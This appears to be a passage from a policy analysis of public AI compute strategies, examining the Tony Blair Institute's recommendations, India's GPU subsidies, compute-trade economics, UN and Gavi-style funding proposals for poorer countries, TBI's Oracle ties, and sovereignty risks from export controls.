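India dropped a plan for a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs and chose instead to subsidise approved users who rent GPUs from private companies. Davies and Vipra put the planned budget at 4,568 crore rupees, or roughly £420 million, over five years. The scheme's pool now has more than 38,000 GPUs. This exceeds TBI's target for Britain, but India has about 20 times as many people and would need around 600,000 GPUs to match that target per person. India also went ahead without the national review that TBI recommends as a first step, and Davies and Vipra note that the country lacks comprehensive data on its current capacity and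 future needs.

Much of this came after TBI's advice, but there is little evidence that the advice caused it. EuroHPC dates from 2018, and TBI used it as a model. The European Commission announced in September 2023 that it would open its supercomputers to AI startups, three months before TBI published the report. The British government had also started the AI Research Resource by then, and the report discusses the chips the government had ordered. Many governments became interested in compute at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and would probably have built much of this without TBI's advice. TBI may have had some influence in Britain, where it had been campaigning for public compute since before the audit, but the dates don't distinguish its influence from that of others asking for the same thing.

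The advice to poorer countries is even harder to assess, because few seem to have followed it. TBI's 2024 edition gives no example of a group of African or Latin American countries that had built a supercomputer together.

### Who benefits from public compute?

You can't tell from GPU counts whether public compute serves the public. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts from Canada, the EU, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that academics are still the main users of many public machines, even where governments hoped to reach a wider group. Most researchers and startups need only a small cluster of GPUs, but they also need help with software and training. A small cluster with many support staff could therefore do more good than a cluster of 30,000 GPUs with few support staff.

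Governments can also buy the wrong machines. The British supercomputer ARCHER2 has only CPUs, which makes it a poor fit for AI research. But some interviewees warned that buying only AI hardware leaves governments with few possible suppliers and weakens their bargaining position.

Davies and Vipra worry most about "value capture", in which private companies keep most of the benefit of public spending. A company may train a model on a public supercomputer and keep all the profits, while Nvidia profits from selling the chips. Subsidies like India's carry a similar risk. Some interviewees said governments can end up paying for deals between large domestic companies and large foreign suppliers that would have happened anyway.

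To prevent this, Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access. For example, users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, but could still sell products based on them. They also recommend independent bodies to allocate computing time, and ten-year budgets, so that a change of government doesn't stop a project halfway.

These conditions have a different purpose from the ones in TBI's 2023 report, which were meant to prevent misuse. The two sets of conditions can conflict, because a developer who has to publish a model can't control what others do with it. TBI's second edition supports both safety requirements and contributions to the "digital commons", but doesn't discuss this conflict. A government could resolve it by exempting models with dangerous abilities from the duty to publish, but would then need people who can test for those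 abilities.

### Cheap power is a small advantage

TBI thinks countries should be selective about what they build. The 2024 edition of its report advises them to use their natural strengths, including clean energy and a cool climate. Finland is its main example. Cold air makes data centres there cheaper to cool, clean sources cover 92% of energy demand, and Google announced a €1 billion expansion of its data centre in Hamina.

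The World Bank economist Michael Lokshin doubts that such strengths are enough. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries. It first estimates what an hour of computing costs to produce in each country, based on electricity, hardware and the data centre itself, and corrects for energy subsidies. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and its price is roughly the same everywhere. Even halving all other costs would therefore save a country only about 5%, and production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries.

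The model then adds the costs of selling abroad. Developers can train AI models almost anywhere, but distance slows responses from finished models, which Lokshin treats as an extra cost. The model also includes a "sovereignty premium", which raises the price when buyers don't trust the country where the machines are. Since production costs are so similar, a modest premium can cancel the benefit of cheap power. With the premium included, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to OECD countries.

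Borrowing costs matter too. A local company that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a big cloud company spends about $0.29 more per GPU-hour as a result. Lokshin calculates that this is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, which implies a difference of about 7 cents.

Actual investment is consistent with this. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank paper, also finds that skilled people, low regulatory friction and low risk matter for cloud services.

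The narrow range of costs is the most reliable part of Lokshin's argument because it follows almost directly from the price of chips. The effect of distrust is less certain because it depends on how much more buyers would pay to avoid a country, which they don't publish. Some other inputs are also rough. The index of grid reliability, for example, includes Lokshin's own scores for grid quality, according to the *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026). The pattern also has exceptions, such as Armenia, where a $4 billion project is installing 50,000 GPUs.

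TBI's own examples mostly support Lokshin. Finland has cheap clean power, but it is also a stable EU country that foreign customers trust. Malaysia had two advantages that have little to do with the price of electricity. Its boom began after neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new data centres for three years, and Malaysia then cut its own approval times from more than three months to as little as seven days.

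TBI's best answer is that power can be scarce even where it isn't expensive. Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands have limited new grid connections for data centres, and TBI expects companies to build the largest ones wherever they can get new power fastest. A company facing a wait of years for a connection may accept higher costs elsewhere. Lokshin's model limits how much each country can produce, but a comparison of hourly costs barely reflects the benefit of opening two years earlier. So spare power can attract data centres, but probably only to countries that investors already trust.

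### Adopting AI before building data centres

Some economists doubt that poorer countries should try to build compute at all. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Grigorian (2026) argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy and often measure its full cost poorly. Grigorian recommends that they concentrate on adopting AI, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it productively.

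TBI would reply that adoption needs compute too, and that countries without it lose talent and the ability to innovate. But a business can use AI by renting compute abroad, and TBI itself recommends cloud services as a short-term solution. In the report's second edition, TBI accepts that some countries may find it "illogical" to invest in systems that will always be second-rate. It also warns that hardware quickly goes out of date, which is especially bad for a government that has to borrow to buy it.

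The two sides agree on more than it seems. A reliable grid, trained people and clear rules on data help businesses use AI even if nobody builds a large data centre in the country. A supercomputer is useful only if enough people know how to use it. An indebted government should therefore probably start with the grid, skills and rules, and rent most of its compute. The main exception is sensitive data that can't legally leave the country, for which it may need a small data centre of its own.

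## Who should pay for poorer countries' compute, and who would control it?

Many governments can't afford the compute that the Tony Blair Institute recommends, so its 2023 report also asks donors, companies and international organisations to help. TBI calls access to compute a "global public good", and it worries that countries without it have no say in how the world governs AI. It makes five proposals:

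- A Compute Development Fund, with money from governments, companies and philanthropists, would subsidise access to AI servers and add to what countries spend on their own data centres.
- GPU debt funds would lend money for more infrastructure, and a GPU reserve would serve as collateral, meaning property that a lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay.
- A Digital Development Corps, with support from the British Foreign Office, would send out volunteers such as students, retirees and technology workers on sabbatical.
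- A British "knowledge exchange bank" would show other countries how to build and use compute.
- An international panel, similar to the one that assesses climate research for the UN, would map access to compute, predict where gaps will widen and keep a register of leading-edge chips.

TBI doesn't put a price on any of these, and it doesn't specify who would decide how the fund spends its money.

The corps and the knowledge bank would be cheap, but they probably wouldn't achieve much alone. Volunteers can teach people to use a GPU cluster but won't stay long enough to keep one running. An engineer on sabbatical from a cloud company may also recommend the products they know best. The knowledge bank needs evidence about what works, and there isn't much. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence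 capacity-building* (2025) that funders lack a shared understanding of which measures close the gaps.

The UN has since created something like the panel TBI wanted, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the panel published a brief on capacity-building in November 2026 that stresses the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. A chip register would be much harder to produce. If it relied on owners to report their chips voluntarily, it would have the same gaps as the TOP500, which doesn't include China's newest machines. Chipmakers' sales records would be more complete, but governments would have to make the companies share them.

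### Borrowing against GPUs

The collateral proposal is the most unusual of the five, and its main problem is that GPUs lose value quickly. In a hypothetical example, a borrower takes out a $10 million loan to buy GPUs that lose 30% of their value every year, and agrees to repay it in five equal yearly payments. The example leaves out interest for simplicity.

| End of year | Value of the GPUs | Still owed if the borrower pays on time | Still owed if the borrower misses that year's payment |
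|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $4.90 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $3.43 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $2.40 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 5 | $1.68 million | $0 | $2 million |

After three years the GPUs are worth $10 million × 0.7³ = $3.43 million, but a borrower who has made every payment still owes $4 million. The lender's risk is larger than this gap, because a borrower in trouble will usually have missed a payment. If the borrower misses the second payment, the lender is owed $8 million and holds chips worth $4.9 million, a shortfall of $3.1 million.

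There are several ways to cover this. The lender could reduce the loan to at most about $5.7 million, so that the GPUs would be worth enough to cover the debt whichever year the borrower first missed a payment. A grant from the Compute Development Fund could pay the other $4.3 million. The borrower could also repay faster, with larger payments. Or a donor could guarantee up to $3.1 million of the loan. If the chips lost half their value each year instead of 30%, that guarantee would have to be $5.5 million.

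TBI's GPU reserve could provide the guarantee, but it should hold cash rather than spare GPUs. Spare GPUs would lose value at the same time as the borrower's GPUs, which is when lenders would most need the guarantee.

A borrower needs income to repay a loan, even with good collateral. The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and says those in the bottom two find it extremely hard to get private loans. It expects them to rely on taxes, philanthropy and aid. GPU debt funds would therefore mostly suit middle-income countries whose data centres have paying customers, while the poorest countries would need grants.

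### The UN's fund is still a proposal

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". In July 2025, Guterres outlined such a fund, which would start with $1–3 billion and help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum level of skills, data, models and compute over two to four years.

His plan is much more specific about control than TBI's. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments. Companies could contribute but shouldn't dominate. Like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the fund could also release money in stages as countries meet agreed targets.

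The source of the plan's funding is less certain. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100–500 million for every $1 trillion of transactions. Guterres points to an airline-ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But the technology companies' contributions would be voluntary, so they could stop paying at any time.

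At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which the United Nations said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon. In late November, allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal. TBI warned in 2024 that a UN fund might be slow because so many people have to approve it, and so far it has been slow.

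Even a $3 billion fund, divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, would give each only about $33 million. That could pay for skills training and a modest cluster, but not for training a leading AI model.

### A Gavi for compute

Gavi is an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. TBI reported in 2024 that the Gates Foundation had started work on a "Gavi for compute" to redistribute computing resources in Africa. In 2025, a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, discussed a similar global alliance. The panelists drew lessons from Gavi about including poorer countries in decisions and securing lasting funding, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

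Gavi is attractive as a model partly because it can spend future aid early. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10–20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges, Gavi gets the cash at once, and the donors' payments gradually repay the investors. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The UN suggests similar bonds for AI.

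However, a vaccine can protect a child for decades, while a GPU is soon out of date. If GPUs lost 30% of their value each year, an illustrative rate, $10 million of them would be worth about $280,000 after ten years, and donors might still be paying for them. Long-term bonds make more sense for things that last, such as power supplies and data-centre buildings, while chips need funding that continues after the first purchase.

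The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are launching "AI 10 Billion", which will start in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The UN agency also has a partnership with the GSMA, the mobile-phone industry's trade association, that prioritises access to compute in Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Large headline figures need some caution. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and a few months later the UN noted that many such announcements were still preliminary and that several had no identified source of money.

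### Credits and shared pools

Compute credits, which are vouchers for time on a provider's machines, provide access faster than building infrastructure does. TBI reports that the US State Department and Nvidia have offered them to emerging economies, and that the Gates Foundation does something similar for health projects. The report doesn't give the value of the credits or the number of GPU-hours people have used.

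Credits suit a researcher who needs a few weeks of computing and has a good internet connection, but they do nothing for the third of humanity that is still offline. The donor also chooses who gets them and when they end. A startup that builds its product on one provider's free service may find it expensive to switch once it has to pay.

Developing countries have increasingly asked for shared computing hardware. India's summit, the first in its series held in the Global South, drew attention to the need to "democratise" AI resources, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Guterres also used the summit to promote a network of centres for AI training and cooperation, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres by July. In November 2026, participants at a UN summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of GPUs that governments, businesses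 and philanthropies would provide together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is still only a proposal, and it is very close to the one TBI made three years earlier.

Africa may need little compute now. A panellist quoted in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* estimated the need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 285 GPUs running continuously, or slightly more than the Czech share of the LUMI supercomputer. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of the smallest fund the UN has considered.

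The figure seems too low for a continent of well over a billion people, so it may cover only certain users, such as researchers. Demand would also grow if compute became cheaper. But if the figure is roughly right, donors could meet the most urgent demand by renting compute, without waiting for a multibillion-dollar fund. Another panellist, Martin Tisné, warned that new data centres could become underused "white elephants", and wanted more investment in open-source software and safe ways to share data.

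### Should governments get close to the cloud companies?

In 2023, TBI claimed that countries with the strongest relationships with large technology providers would be "best placed" to provide good computing infrastructure. It pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had 65% of the cloud market, and that technology companies help pay for the undersea cables that connect countries to the internet.

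These companies can clearly build faster than most governments. But TBI doesn't compare countries that have close ties to the companies with similar countries that don't. Companies also seek close ties with governments in rich, stable markets, which would probably have good infrastructure anyway. TBI also credits the state with a central role in the progress of its "Rising Giants", including Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

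Critics fear "digital colonialism", in which foreign companies take most of the profits and data from poorer countries and leave them dependent. *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (Khan, 2026) reports that ministers called in September 2026 for joint action to avoid a "colonisation" of advanced technology. The second edition of TBI's report mostly treats digital colonialism as a "narrative" that makes governments reluctant to work with American companies. TBI thinks this reluctance slows those governments down, although it also recommends supporting local companies.

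Governments have practical reasons to worry. In 2021, Rwanda issued a public tender to replace database software from Oracle, an American software and cloud company, because it found the support and licences too expensive. In this common form of lock-in, a system is easy to adopt, but once a government has stored its records in it and trained its staff on it, leaving becomes expensive and the supplier can charge more.

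Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions" of countries that pool machines and expertise to depend less on the AI superpowers. Sabin's *UN agency and DFINITY launch sovereign AI pilots for governments* (2026) reports that a UN agency is testing an alternative to the big cloud companies with DFINITY, a Swiss-based organisation. These options reduce dependence on the largest companies, but a coalition still depends on chip suppliers.

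### TBI's ties to Oracle

Some of the companies that could profit from TBI's advice also helped shape the reports. The 2023 steering committee included employees of Oracle, the chip designer Graphcore and the computer maker Fujitsu. The 2024 committee included employees of those three companies and of Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip startup Vaire Computing. Half of its 12 members worked for technology companies.

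TBI has also received donations and pledges of at least £257 million since 2021 from the foundation of Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymous. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and said their work had come to feel like "tech sales". Two recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft report.

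TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate entities, and that it doesn't advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. It said it stays out of its client governments' procurement. Its chief policy strategist said there was no conflict of interest and that donations were ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman don't suggest that anyone broke the law.

They also don't mention the compute reports, and parts of the audit are hard to reconcile with a bias towards Oracle. The indicator for parallel computing credits countries for hosting Oracle's competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not for hosting Oracle. TBI also tells governments to fix the power supply before buying a supercomputer, which would probably delay server sales. A former TBI analyst complained that senior colleagues had dismissed concerns about power supply in Africa, but the compute reports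 strongly emphasize it.

A more plausible worry is that the funding and the committees favour the technology industry as a whole. An institute that works closely with technology companies may be too ready to believe that governments should do the same. The claim about strong relationships therefore deserves the most scepticism, because it has little evidence behind it and suits every large provider, including Oracle. TBI should also have been more open, since the acknowledgements in both editions thank Oracle's representative but don't mention Ellison's donations.

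### Control, steer or depend

TBI's position has since become more careful. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), published in January, it argues that almost no country can build everything it needs, so sovereignty should mean having real choices. It distinguishes three approaches:

- Control means that a state owns a system or has exclusive command of it. TBI gives the example of Japan's investment in its next big supercomputer, FugakuNEXT.
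- Steer means that a state influences systems it doesn't own, through regulation, purchasing, partnerships and technical standards.
- Depend means that a state relies on foreign providers. A "maker" negotiates joint development or the transfer of technology, while a "taker" adopts a foreign system as it is.

A country can choose a different approach for each part of AI, from energy and chips to data and skills. India, for example, controls its digital identity system, steers model development and depends on others for advanced chips.

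The framework is useful because it makes governments ask which systems they can't do without. But it can also make dependence look like a strategy, when a small, poor country may simply have no alternative. TBI says the three approaches are not steps on a ladder, and it describes Kenya's reliance on foreign companies as a way to build sovereignty. It also admits that steering can become "symbolic" if a state lacks the power to enforce rules or shape demand.

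TBI's best answer is for poorer countries to form regional blocs that buy access to compute jointly. It also recommends multi-year contracts that guarantee a minimum amount of compute, stable prices and no interruptions. A bloc of ten small countries is a more valuable customer than any one of them, but its members will struggle to agree on terms if some want American suppliers and others want Chinese ones.

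In February 2026 TBI applied similar thinking to poorer countries in *Low- and middle- income countries should treat AI as public infrastructure*. The institute treats compute and energy, like roads, as foundations for development, but advises governments to focus on using AI rather than competing to build the most advanced systems. This brings TBI closer to economists such as Grigorian, who want indebted governments to concentrate on adopting AI.

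### When an ally cuts off access

Even if a contract bars a company from ending a service, the company's government can still order it to do so. In 2026 American export controls temporarily forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to its newest models. In July a committee of the British parliament warned that the United Kingdom "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", as the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports.

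Oxford researchers told parliament that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that decides who can use the machines. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said that servers in Britain could become unusable if the companies or their governments restricted access. Britain is a close ally of the United States, so a poorer country with less influence in Washington has more reason to worry about losing access.

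This is a serious problem for TBI's access agreements, and for the similar "continuity clauses" that the T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommends. Such clauses protect a country against a supplier that wants to raise prices or serve a richer customer first. They probably won't help against export controls, since a company will obey its own government over a foreign contract.

TBI wants governments to have enough compute at home to run trained models for critical services, such as hospitals and border control, even if foreign suppliers cut them off. Governments could use open-weight models, which they can download and keep. More countries could afford this, since they wouldn't have to train a model themselves.

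The Oxford researchers go further and propose that Britain develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium similar to the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. That is realistic only for countries with a lot of money and expertise. A small cluster under its own control would protect a poorer country better. The country would still have to buy replacement chips from abroad, but a supplier that refused to sell them couldn't switch off the chips the country already had, so the government would have a few years to find another supplier.
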